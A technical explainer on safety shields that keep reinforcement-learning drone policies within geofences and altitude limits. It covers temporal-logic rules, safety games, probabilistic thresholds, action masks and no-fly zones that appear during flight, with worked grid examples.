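# Automaton shields that keep learned drone policies inside geofences and airspace limits

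## Geofences, learned flight policies and shields

A geofence is a virtual boundary in the air that an aircraft must stay inside or outside. Operators use geofences to keep drones away from airports and military bases, below a height limit, or within a strip of permitted airspace. Some drones are now flown by a neural network instead of a hand-written program, and the network itself doesn't guarantee that the drone will obey a geofence. A shield is a checker outside the network that adds this guarantee. It compares each proposed action with written safety rules and a model of flight, and permits only actions from which the drone can still keep the rules. The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

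In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe how to shield a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial, error and numerical reward. They compute the shield in advance from a safety automaton and an abstraction. The safety automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks the flight step by step and enters a bad state when the flight breaks a rule. The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model of the drone and its surroundings. The shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

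Take a drone that carries a parcel to a customer four kilometres from its depot. A hospital helipad lies on the straight line between them, inside a no-fly circle with a radius of 500 metres. A ceiling forbids flight more than 100 metres above the ground. Over the last kilometre the city admits drones only in a corridor 60 metres wide, above a railway line. (These figures, and the others for this drone below, are illustrative.)

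### Boundaries in the air

The circle around the helipad is a keep-out geofence, which the drone must stay outside. The corridor is a keep-in geofence, and so is the ceiling, which limits how high the drone may fly. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) also separates static geofences, which come from a database of fixed places, from dynamic ones, which software generates during the flight, such as a sphere around another drone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists simple geofence shapes: polygons with a latitude and longitude for each corner, rectangles between minimum and maximum coordinates, and a point with a distance. The corridor needs a polygon, while a point and a distance are enough to describe the helipad's circle.

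Height is harder to specify, because "100 metres" is ambiguous without a reference. Height above ground is the distance to the terrain directly below the drone. Altitude above sea level does not depend on the terrain. Drone missions also use height above the launch point. The test mission in *DesCert* (2022) does this for a rotorcraft flown by ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot.

Suppose the depot stands 200 metres above sea level and the route crosses a valley whose floor lies at 150 metres. The drone climbs to 80 metres above the depot and stays level, at 280 metres above sea level. Over the depot it is 20 metres below the 100-metre ceiling, but over the valley it is 130 metres above the ground, 30 metres too high. A shield that enforces the ceiling must therefore subtract the terrain elevation from the drone's altitude above sea level at every point of the route, and a ten-metre error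 in the terrain map moves the enforced ceiling by ten metres.

### What a learned policy controls

A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that maps what the drone observes to its next action. Drone control has layers, and the type of action depends on the layer at which the policy takes over, which can be any of them. A conventional autopilot takes a waypoint (a position to fly to) and turns it into motor commands through successive controllers for position, velocity, attitude (the tilt of the airframe) and rotation rate. Engineers tune each controller to the drone's mass, inertia, motors and thrust limits (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026, *VLN on the Fly*).

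The policy in *OpenFlyV2* (2026) works near the top of the control stack, predicting twelve waypoints at a time from a camera image and a written instruction. It has flown on a commercial DJI drone. The policy in *Exp2VLA* (2026) outputs a forward velocity, a vertical velocity and a turn rate. Tayar and colleagues worked at the lowest level, replacing the whole cascade of controllers with a pretrained network of only 2,084 parameters that turns the drone's state relative to a target position into motor commands.

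The choice of layer is a trade-off between agility and easy transfer from simulation to a real drone. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared policies that command velocities, total thrust with rotation rates, or the thrust of each rotor. Policies that command velocities transfer easily because an existing controller handles the low-level control, but they give up much of the drone's agility. Policies that command thrust with rotation rates transferred more robustly than those that command single-rotor thrust, and flew a real quadrotor at over 45 km/h.

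The layer at which a shield acts determines how much physics its model must include. A model for shielding waypoints needs little more than geometry, provided the autopilot tracks the path closely. For velocity commands, the model must also include how fast the drone can brake, and for motor commands it must also predict tilt, spin and rotor speed. The simulator that Kaufmann and colleagues built describes a quadrotor with 17 numbers. If a finite model divides each of them into ten steps, it has 10<sup>17</sup> states, compared with 10<sup>3</sup> for position alone and 10<sup>6</sup> for position and velocity. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), current shielding methods can handle billions of states, or around 10<sup>9</sup>. The count is crude, and a good abstraction drops whatever does not matter for safety, but it is still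 a strong reason to shield waypoints or velocities and leave the motors to the autopilot.

### Why a penalty does not make a rule

The obvious way to teach a policy to avoid the helipad is to deduct points whenever it enters the circle during training. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, did this for a simulated aircraft on a grid 40 nautical miles square. The agent lost 200 points for entering a circular no-fly zone and earned up to 200 for leaving the grid at the right place. The trained agent curved round the zone and reached its target, but the only evidence of its compliance is one sample episode, so we can't tell how often it would have entered the zone in others.

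There is also a problem of principle. Training maximises expected reward, and in an expectation a rare breach can pay for itself. Say that the parcel drone earns 200 points for a delivery, that a breach costs 200 and ends the flight, and that the detour around the helipad costs 8 points in lost time. A route that skims the circle, and enters it with probability *p*, has an expected value of

200(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 200 − 400*p*.

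The detour is worth 192 points. Skimming has a higher expected score whenever *p*, the chance of breaking the rule, is below 2%, so a perfectly trained policy may break the rule on nearly one flight in fifty. With a penalty of *C* points, the threshold becomes 8/(200 + *C*). Raising *C* to 1,800 lowers the threshold to 0.4%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

Trained policies are also imperfect, and they meet conditions that the simulator lacked. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names aerodynamic drag and radio interference as unmodelled effects that can lead a pretrained drone agent to unsafe actions. The simulator in *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also undoes constraint violations by returning the agent to its state before the offending action, which is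 impossible once a real drone has crossed a boundary.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) directly compares an agent trained with a penalty to agents behind a shield. A simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region, so it could not follow the whole path closely without breaking the limit. The agent trained with a penalty broke the limit, while the shielded agents stayed in the safe region throughout. However, this shield predicted reachable positions during the flight and did not use an automaton.

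More careful training narrows the gap. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) replace the penalty with a constraint, such as a cap on the probability of a collision during an episode. They flew the resulting policy on a small Crazyflie drone without collisions. Their proof holds with high probability and up to an estimation error, and they acknowledge that the practical implementation does not meet all of its assumptions. A cap on the probability of failure is useful to an operator who must stay out of a helipad's airspace on every flight, but it gives no way to stop a particular action that is about to cause a failure.

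### Between the policy and the autopilot

A shield stops that action by acting between the policy's output and the autopilot's input. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the parcel drone is just south of the helipad's circle and its policy can move it one step north, east, south or west, a pre-shield removes "north" from the list before the policy chooses. A post-shield lets the policy choose "north" but sends "east" to the autopilot instead.

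The action mask in *Learning to Recharge* (2023), which keeps a simulated drone out of no-fly zones, works like a pre-shield. It sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity, so the policy can never select it. The mask comes in several strengths. An "immediate" mask removes actions that would put the drone in a no-fly zone at the next step. An "invariant" mask also removes actions after which the battery could no longer carry the drone to a landing zone. A shield looks ahead in the same way, unlike a simple position check, and rejects a step that is harmless in itself if it makes a later violation unavoidable. Finding all such steps means solving a game between the drone and its surroundings.

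Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tested a post-shield on a real Crazyflie drone in a narrowing laboratory canyon. For each proposed action, the shield calculates every state the drone could reach under the expected disturbances. If any of these states touches an obstacle, or if the drone might be unable to get back to where it is now, the shield sends a backup controller's action instead. The experiment tested the shield with walls, not airspace limits.

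Koenighofer and colleagues compare the two designs mainly by how well they fit the learning algorithm. A pre-shield leaves the final choice of action to the policy, which has more information about the task, but the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield is easy to attach to almost anything. During training, however, it can obscure which action earned a reward, unless the trainer credits the reward to the action the drone actually took. This drawback disappears after training, and a post-shield is the practical option for a finished policy that an operator cannot modify.

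Either design needs a fallback for when the drone has already left the region where the shield can keep it safe, perhaps after a gust. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action such as braking or landing. Airspace limits make this harder, because hovering in front of a wall avoids a collision, but a drone hovering inside the helipad's circle is still breaking the rule.

### Four responses to a boundary

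"Geofencing" covers systems that respond to a boundary in quite different ways. The mildest response is to warn the pilot, who then decides what to do. With the parcel drone, nobody may be watching closely enough to react. A system can also refuse take-off inside a restricted zone, which helps when the launch site is restricted but doesn't keep the drone away from a helipad two kilometres along the route.

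A third response is for the autopilot to brake, turn back or land once it detects that the drone has crossed the boundary. By then the violation has happened, and momentum carries the drone further out. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, all of it outside the geofence.

A shield is of the remaining kind, which blocks the action beforehand. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a cruder method as its baseline, a switch that hands control to a recovery controller once the aircraft comes within a fixed distance of the geofence. This amounts to shrinking the permitted area on every side. The fixed distance has to suit the fastest approach, which is too much for tight airspace. Taking 37.5 metres off each side of the 60-metre corridor leaves no room to fly. A drone that flies straight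 along the corridor has almost no sideways speed and could safely pass much closer to the edge. A shield whose model includes velocity can distinguish this drone from one flying fast towards the edge.

Another shortcut is to check only the destination. In the indoor flights by Tayar and colleagues, a supervisor accepts a target only if it lies inside a box around the take-off point. In two of six flights through clutter, no target passed the supervisor's checks, and the drone sensibly executed no trajectory. But the parcel customer's address is a legal destination with a no-fly circle in the way, so something has to check the path too.

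### How much evidence there is

Very few studies test an automaton shield on airspace limits. In one of the closest, *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), a simulated drone has to stay out of four circular zones. Koenighofer and colleagues also demonstrate their shields on a parcel drone, but it moves between buildings on a grid. They describe shielding as having begun in computer games and only recently reached robotics. Most of the evidence on enforced airspace limits therefore comes from related work, and how far it applies to automaton shields varies by study.

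Obstacle avoidance is the problem closest to geofencing. A shield treats both buildings and no-fly zones as sets of forbidden positions, so an obstacle test can show whether the shield runs fast enough for flight and whether its replacement action works. It cannot show whether the drone can locate a legal boundary. The shield in *Aero-VPA* (2026) sits between a learned policy and the flight controller, runs 100 times a second, and relies on a depth camera with no map. It might well stop the parcel drone short of the hospital's wall, but it would let the drone fly into the no-fly circle because the circle's boundary is invisible to a camera.

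Tests with human pilots can stand in for tests with learned policies when the question is whether a limit is enforced. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) argues that a limit enforced inside the control loop holds whether the command comes from a pilot or a higher-level controller. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a pilot in an F-16 tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet into a geofence, and the system kept it flying parallel to the boundary. This is good evidence that software can overrule persistent commands in real flight, but it does not show whether a learned policy would still complete its delivery when its commands are overruled.

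The F-16 system is also a safety filter, a checker that alters continuous flight commands using a model of the aircraft's motion, usually without an automaton. Such filters provide solid evidence about fixed boundaries, but much less about rules that depend on earlier events, such as "enter the corridor only after clearance, and leave it within two minutes". Automata are most useful for rules of this second kind.

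## How a shield is computed from airspace limits

Before a program can enforce a rule, someone has to write it in a notation the program can check. Shield designers usually choose linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events in discrete time steps. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). G means "at this step and every later one", and X means "at the next step".

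At each step, software attaches labels to the parcel drone's position: *helipad* if the drone is inside the no-fly circle, *high* if it is above the ceiling, *final* if it is over the last kilometre of the route, and *corridor* if it is inside the permitted strip. The three fixed limits are then:

- G ¬*helipad* (the drone is never in a forbidden cell)
- G ¬*high* (it is never above the ceiling)
- G (¬*final* ∨ *corridor*) (at every step it either has not reached the last kilometre or is inside the corridor)

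The third formula needs its first half because the depot lies outside the corridor. A plain "G *corridor*" would be false at take-off.

All three are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues define these as rules for which every violating flight has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Alechina and Logan, in the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give an equivalent test on the formula, which may use only G and X, with "not" applied to single labels. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" fails both tests because the delivery could still come later, while "The drone delivers within 30 minutes" passes because a missed deadline can't be undone. A shield can therefore enforce the airspace limits while the policy handles the delivery.

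### When a rule needs memory

The safety automaton for G ¬*helipad* has two states, "lawful" and "bad". It starts in "lawful" and moves permanently to "bad" at the first step labeled *helipad*. The automata for the other two limits, and for all three joined by "and", have the same shape. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this holds for any rule that only restricts the label of each single step. Such an automaton stores no history of a lawful flight, so a list of forbidden cells can replace it.

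Memory becomes necessary when the same position can be legal or illegal depending on what came before. One of the rules that Alshiekh and colleagues tested is of this kind: a robot on a 9-by-9 grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. For the parcel drone, suppose the railway lets it hover above a station platform for at most three steps in a row. With *p* for "above the platform", the formula is

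G (¬*p* ∨ X¬*p* ∨ XX¬*p* ∨ XXX¬*p*),

or "in any four consecutive steps, the drone is away from the platform at least once". The automaton for this rule is a counter with four safe states, 0 to 3, and a bad state. Each step above the platform raises the count by one, a step elsewhere resets it to zero, and a fourth step in a row leads to "bad". At a count of 2 the drone may stay for another step, and at a count of 3 it must leave. No list of cells can express that difference.

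The counter is also useful as an input to the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner receives the shield's state as an extra input, so that it can learn to leave the platform in time. A finished policy behind a post-shield is just as safe without this input, but it cannot predict when the shield will override its actions.

### From the automaton to a game

The automaton encodes only the rule, so the abstraction has to describe how the drone can move. It divides the airspace into cells and lists, for each cell and action, every cell the drone could be in one step later. The list must be conservative, meaning that it may include moves the real drone could never make but must not omit any that it could. For the same reason, a cell that lies partly inside a no-fly zone counts as forbidden. The designer can leave some details out of the abstraction, and Koenighofer and colleagues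 give the temperature and the delivery address as examples. Leaving out such details often lets a designer compute a shield for a task that is much too large for computing the best policy.

The next step combines the two machines into a model called the product. Each state of the product pairs a cell with an automaton state, so "above the platform, count 2" and "above the platform, count 3" are now different states with different futures.

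The product becomes a game between the drone and the wind. The drone chooses an action, and then the wind determines which of the outcomes on the list occurs. The game has no probabilities, so a gust that comes once a year counts as much as one that comes every minute. The drone wins if it never enters a bad state.

A program solves this game backwards, starting from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state as dangerous.
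2. Look for unmarked states in which, whatever the drone does, some choice by the wind leads to a marked state. Mark these too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The procedure ends because the model is finite and every round but the last marks at least one more state. The unmarked states form the winning region. In each one, the drone has at least one action whose outcomes all stay in the region, since otherwise step 2 would have marked the state. A final pass lists all such actions for each unmarked state in a table, which is the shield. In flight, a pre-shield reads the row for the current state, and a post-shield checks whether the policy's action is in that row.

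### A no-fly zone in a southwest wind

Koenighofer and colleagues work through this procedure on a grid with columns 1 to 6 from west to east and rows A to F from south to north. In the part they analyse, the drone can fly north or east, and a southwest wind can push either move diagonally to the northeast. Two of the blocked cells, 5A and 5B, are part of a building, but the calculation would be the same if they were part of a no-fly zone.

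Suppose a drone is in cell 4A, just west of the zone. If it flies east, it enters 5A, or 5B if the wind pushes it. If it flies north, it should arrive in 4B, but the wind can carry it to 5B instead. The drone can end up in the zone either way, so 4A is dangerous even though a drone there is not breaking any rule.

To see how the danger spreads, suppose the zone fills cells 5A to 5D and the rest of the grid is open.

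| Round | Newly marked cells | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | Both actions can end in the zone |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Both actions can end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Both actions can end in 3B |
| 4 | none | The marking is complete |

Cell 4D is not dangerous because a drone that flies north from there ends up in 4E or 5E, both outside the zone. The six dangerous cells form a triangle upwind of the zone. If the drone enters 2A, a steady wind can take it through 3B and 4C into 5D, whichever actions it chooses. Koenighofer and colleagues trace a diverted path from 2A in their own grid. The shield prevents this at 1A, four columns from the zone, by permitting "north" and blocking "east". A fixed margin one cell wide would not help, because by the time the drone reached 3B the wind could already force it through the margin.

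The result depends heavily on which actions the model contains. If the model also let the drone hover, and wind never moved a hovering drone, the drone could wait in 4A forever and the whole triangle would disappear. If the real drone cannot hold its position in that wind, a shield computed from this model will allow actions it should block.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of shields built this way. The first is correctness, which means that no flight the policy, shield and environment can produce together breaks the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action open. This holds because the flight starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there for every outcome in the model, and the region contains no bad state. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, so the guarantee covers an untrained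 network as well as a trained one.

The second property is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if no shield computed from the abstraction alone could safely allow it. Alshiekh and colleagues show this by constructing, for each blocked action, an environment that agrees with the abstraction and the flight so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the policy does afterwards.

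Both proofs assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, and that the designer has built a conservative abstraction of it. They also assume that the drone starts in the winning region and that the shield receives the drone's correct state. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. A geofence has the same weakness, because a wrong position estimate makes the shield read the wrong row of its table.

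The shield's abstraction is false if, for example, it allows the wind to move the drone by one cell and a gust moves it by two. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the drone, since a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. They merge all such cases into a "paradise state", from which the drone can no longer lose, so the shield permits every action there. The theorem needs this convention, but it is the wrong default for an aircraft because the restrictions would lapse just when the model had failed. Alechina and Logan call the convention a "debatable choice". A shield for a real drone would do better to find the drone's new cell and continue from there, or to start a backup manoeuvre.

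### When no safe action exists

Sometimes the backward marking covers the launch site or the whole grid, and then no shield exists. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirements in that case, if possible. An operator cannot relax a legal limit, but can change the model by flying the drone more slowly, using smaller cells, or assuming weaker wind and canceling flights on days when the wind is stronger than assumed.

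*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that computes shields and connects them to common training programs. When a drone has left the winning region, the library's pre-shield offers the least risky actions, and its post-shield uses a replacement action that the user chooses.

The least-risk rule makes sense for a drone outside the zone, but it soon stops being useful once the drone is inside. TempestPy scores an action by the risk of the states it leads to, so in a cell just inside the edge, leaving the zone scores better than flying further in. Deeper inside, every neighbouring cell is already a violation, so all actions have the same risk of 1 and the rule can't rank them. A model written for buildings may not even contain moves out of the forbidden cells, because a crash ends the flight. A shield for a no-fly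 zone therefore needs a separate exit rule, such as "fly to the nearest legal cell".

### Replacing "never" with a risk threshold

A shield that assumes the worst possible wind at every step is very cautious. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the probabilities in the model. It permits an action if the drone can still keep the probability of reaching a bad state within the next *h* steps at or below a threshold ε after taking it.

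The horizon is limited to *h* steps because small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% per step comes to 2% over 20 steps, but to more than 99% over 5,000. Without this limit, almost any risk per step would become a certainty, and the shield would forbid nearly everything that an absolute shield forbids. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission time or the expected battery life as the horizon.

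The computation again works backwards, with numbers in place of marks. Let *x*<sub>h</sub>(4A) be the lowest achievable probability of entering the zone within *h* steps from cell 4A, and let the wind divert a move with a probability of 5%. Then

*x*<sub>h</sub>(4A) = min { 0.95 *x*<sub>h−1</sub>(4B) + 0.05 *x*<sub>h−1</sub>(5B), 0.95 *x*<sub>h−1</sub>(5A) + 0.05 *x*<sub>h−1</sub>(5B) }.

The first expression is for flying north and the second for flying east. Cells in the zone have the value 1, so flying east is certain to cause a violation. With the zone from 5A to 5D and a horizon of 20 steps, the risk is 5% in 4C, 9.75% in 4B and 14.3% in 4A, because the drone needs one, two or three moves north to get clear and the wind can divert it on each move. In 2A the risk is 0.0125%, since the drone enters the zone only if the wind diverts it three times in a row. The absolute shield treats 2A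 and 4A alike, whereas a shield with a threshold of 3% lets the drone fly through 2A but still blocks every deliberate move into 4A, 4B or 4C.

Koenighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% in a simulation in which a drone delivers a package among buildings. Each cell had its own wind direction and a 5% chance that the wind would displace the drone, and the horizon was 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but slightly further from the walls. With a threshold of 0%, it flew around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. With either of the nonzero thresholds, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield.

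The threshold ε does not cap the risk of the whole flight. Koenighofer and colleagues show why with a four-step example. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails with a probability of 10%. The threshold is also 10%. The shield permits B at every step because the agent could take A from then on. An agent that always takes B therefore fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked the risk already taken could prevent this, but Koenighofer and colleagues describe such designs as conservative and hard to compute.

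Newer work tries to close this gap. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained with its shield is safe with respect to a chosen threshold, provided that the safety-relevant dynamics are known. The method enlarges the set of states and actions, which can slow learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simpler kind of shield, with which the drone may still reach a state that has no sufficiently safe action. In such a state, the shield permits only actions close to the safest one. It also works with interval models, which give a range for each probability. These models suit wind because few operators know whether the chance of a gust is 5% or 8%.

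### The size of the game

Computing a shield requires solving a game, which takes time proportional to the game's size. Both the rule and the model of flight contribute to that size.

Alechina and Logan explain that, in the worst case, the size of the rule's automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A function such as 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> equals 256 for *n* = 3, 65,536 for *n* = 4 and over four billion for *n* = 5. Fixed airspace limits need far fewer states. The joint automaton for any number of no-fly zones has one safe state, and the platform rule needs only four. The worst case becomes a concern when a specification combines many rules about timing and order, or restrictions that switch on and off during a flight.

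The flight model usually adds more states to the game than the automaton does. An invented airspace of 50 by 50 cells with 12 altitude bands has 30,000 positions, and an automaton with four states brings the game to 120,000 states. If the model also includes velocity, with five values in each of three directions, each state splits into 125, for a total of 15 million. With six actions per state and five wind outcomes per action, the solver has 450 million transitions to examine.

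This grid is still too coarse for the parcel drone. If it covers an area four kilometres square, each cell is 80 metres wide, too wide to fit inside a 60-metre-wide corridor. A conservative abstraction would mark the entire corridor as forbidden, and there would be no shield. Up to three 20-metre cells fit across the corridor, but using them multiplies the number of states by 16, to 240 million.

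The published examples are much smaller. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for the 9-by-9 grid with bombs in 2 seconds on a desktop computer, and one for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent in 0.6 seconds. Their water tank example has a timing rule, that the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time, and its game has 602 states. Koenighofer and colleagues' figure of billions of states applies only to the best current methods. Pranger and Könighofer say that TempestPy's model checking is limited to small state spaces because it represents each state explicitly, and that they plan to replace it with a symbolic method.

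Leaving out velocity shrinks the model by a factor of 125, but the proof no longer holds. A model that tracks only position gives the same state to a drone hovering next to the helipad's circle and one approaching it at 15 metres per second. If "brake" means "stay in this cell", the model is wrong about the fast drone, which needs 37.5 metres to stop and may slide into the next cell. The abstraction is then no longer conservative, so the theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues does not apply.

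The designer could repair this by letting "brake" end in either the same cell or the next one, but that makes the model so conservative that it is nearly useless. Since the model does not record that the drone has slowed down, the opponent in the game can choose "the next cell" at every step, and the braking drone never stops. If turning back is just as unreliable, the marking spreads from the zone across the whole grid. To account for braking, the designer has to either include velocity in the model or cap the speed so low that the autopilot can always stop within the cell. The cap keeps the game small but reduces the drone's performance.

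### Masks written by hand

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid the game altogether. Their designer writes one formula for each action, which states when the drone may take it. The formulas refer only to the present and the past, with operators such as "in the previous step" and "since". A rule for entering the corridor could be

(¬*withdrawn*) S *cleared*,

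where S stands for "since". It is true if the drone has received a clearance and nobody has withdrawn it since then. To evaluate such a formula, the software needs only the current labels and the truth values of the formula's parts at the previous step, so the work per step does not grow with the length of the flight.

This means masks take much less computation than shields. The number of features the learner must observe grows linearly with the length of the formulas, and the number of states grows exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. Varricchione and colleagues also prove that masks can restrict actions in every way that shields can, if they have access to the same information, including the state of the abstraction.

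With a mask, the designer has to do the planning that the game would have done. The water tank holds up to 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. Alshiekh and colleagues' synthesis computes that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because it would then have to stay open for three seconds. In the mask for the same tank, the designer wrote the number 93 into the formula.

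In the wind grid, a designer might reasonably write "do not fly north if the cell to the north or northeast is in the zone" and a similar rule for east. These rules keep the drone out of the zone on the next step, but they let it fly from 2A to 3B, and from there the wind can take it to 4C, where the mask forbids both actions. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available and leave the designer to ensure this. They guarantee that the policy obeys the mask, which protects the airspace limit only if the mask is right. They recommend masks when the link between rules and actions is straightforward or when no abstraction is available. A clearance rule fits that description well, but avoiding a no-fly zone in wind does not. Their experiments used small grid worlds with a serving robot and a boat, not drones.

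### Shields without a grid

Another way to deal with the computational load is to stop dividing the airspace into cells. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write the specification over real numbers. Their formulas are built from comparisons between quantities instead of the true-or-false labels used in ordinary temporal logic. The corridor becomes "the sideways distance from the centre line is at most 30 metres", which is exact and does not depend on cell size.

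For a drone that flies straight at a boundary in still air, the winning region is the single inequality *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, where *v* is the drone's speed, *a* its braking deceleration and *d* its distance from the boundary. A grid needs thousands of position and velocity cells to approximate the same region, and it must treat any cell only partly inside that region as unsafe.

When actions are continuous, the shield can also correct a policy that commands a slightly excessive velocity by looking for the closest safe one, whereas a grid shield has to choose from a handful of fixed moves. But with continuous actions, no finite table shows that a safe action always exists, so Kim and colleagues check before deployment that every state has at least one, a property they call realizability.

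An algorithm can decide this question only for some kinds of arithmetic, so the designer has to keep the equations of motion simple enough. The equations must also be known and deterministic, so that each action in each state has exactly one outcome. The southwest wind that made cell 4A dangerous violates that requirement. For a drone outdoors, the designer must add the wind to the equations as a bounded error, or the proof will apply only to still air.

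## Airspace limits that change during flight

Suppose a fire breaks out beside the railway while the parcel drone is on its way, and the authorities close the airspace above it to make room for a helicopter. The drone receives the new zone by radio. However, its shield is a table computed before take-off that still lists the cells above the fire as legal, so it won't stop the policy from flying the drone there.

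The correctness proof by Alshiekh and colleagues holds for any policy, but only for the specification used to compute the shield, and a new zone changes that specification. Forbidding only the cells inside the new zone isn't enough. In the wind grid, six cells upwind of the zone were also dangerous, and finding them would require running the backward marking again.

All parts of the flight software also have to switch to the new data at the same time. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, some of which can lead a drone into a restricted zone. One PX4 flaw appears when an operator changes the altitude of the drone's home position during flight. The drone keeps flying to a target height based on the old value, but its arrival check uses the new one, so it can circle the waypoint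 indefinitely. These flaws are in conventional autopilots, but a similar mismatch could occur if a shield used a new map while the backup manoeuvre used an old one.

### A rule with time to leave

If a drone is already inside the zone when the restriction takes effect, it starts in a bad state under the rule "never be in the zone". That state is outside the winning region, so the correctness theorem does not apply.

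A workable rule has to give the drone time to get out. Take the rule "once the zone is active, leave within three steps and do not return until it is lifted". Let *in* mean that the zone is active and the drone is inside it, and *out* that the zone is active and the drone is outside it. The rule is then

G (¬*in* ∨ X¬*in* ∨ XX¬*in* ∨ XXX¬*in*) ∧ G (¬*out* ∨ X¬*in*).

The first half has the same form as the platform rule and gives the drone three moves to leave the zone. The second half forbids it to enter while the zone is active.

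The automaton has five safe states and one bad state. It stays in "inactive" until the zone takes effect. If the drone is outside the zone then, the automaton moves to "outside", and any later entry leads to "bad". If the drone is inside, the automaton moves to "3 moves left" and counts down at each step that the drone remains inside. It moves to "outside" once the drone leaves, or to "bad" if the drone is still inside after its last move. Lifting the zone returns the automaton from any safe state to "inactive".

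To see what the shield permits, suppose the zone is a long strip eight cells wide and the air is still. At each step the drone can fly one cell towards the nearest edge ("out"), hover, or fly one cell further in ("deeper").

| Automaton state | Exit 1 move away | Exit 2 moves away | Exit 3 moves away | Exit 4 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves left | out, hover, deeper | out, hover | out | none |
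| 2 moves left | out, hover | out | none | none |
| 1 move left | out | none | none | none |

The rule gives a drone three moves to leave, so a drone two moves from the exit can hover once before it has to fly out with both remaining moves. A drone one move from the exit may even fly deeper first. Minimal interference allows this because the drone can still leave in time. An authority that wants drones to leave at once has to write a stricter rule, for example that every move must bring the drone closer to the edge.

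### When the exit is four moves away

If the exit is four moves away when the zone takes effect, the shield has no safe action available. Even on the shortest route, the drone is still one cell inside the zone after three moves, and the automaton enters "bad".

The designer can prevent this by modeling activation as a move the environment may make at any step of the game. Backward marking then forbids the cells four moves deep even while the zone is inactive, because the zone might take effect just as the drone arrives. In the eight-cell strip, these cells are the two middle columns, so the drone can never cross the strip, even on days when the zone stays inactive. The widest potential zone it can cross is six cells. Each extra move of advance notice from the authority adds two cells to that width.

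Without such a precaution, the drone needs a separate exit rule, like any drone caught inside a no-fly zone. It leaves one step late if it flies straight out and two steps late if it hovers first, so the rule should minimise the steps it spends inside the zone after the deadline.

### Preparing for zones in advance

An operator may know some likely zones before the flight, such as the airspace over a stadium that closes on match days. A program can compute a shield for every combination of these zones in advance, so the drone only has to switch tables during flight. The number of combinations doubles with each zone, so ten zones give 1,024. With the grid of 30,000 positions from the previous section, that makes more than 30 million states before the designer adds countdowns or velocity.

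Switching between separate tables is also risky. Each table is computed as if its zones stay fixed, so when the switch happens the drone may be in a cell that is safe in the old table and dangerous in the new one. A single game that includes zone activation avoids this problem, but it produces the uncrossable strips.

*A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* allows a drone to take a geofence from a data source during flight. Such a geofence can have a shape and position that no stored table contains, such as one drawn around a fire that nobody foresaw.

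### Recomputing in flight

The drone could instead compute its shield as it flies. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the fact that many agents do not have to make a decision at every step. While the agent travels from one decision point to the next, the shield computes how safe each action available there will be. It analyses only the decision points the agent reaches, which makes the method suitable for large or changing environments.

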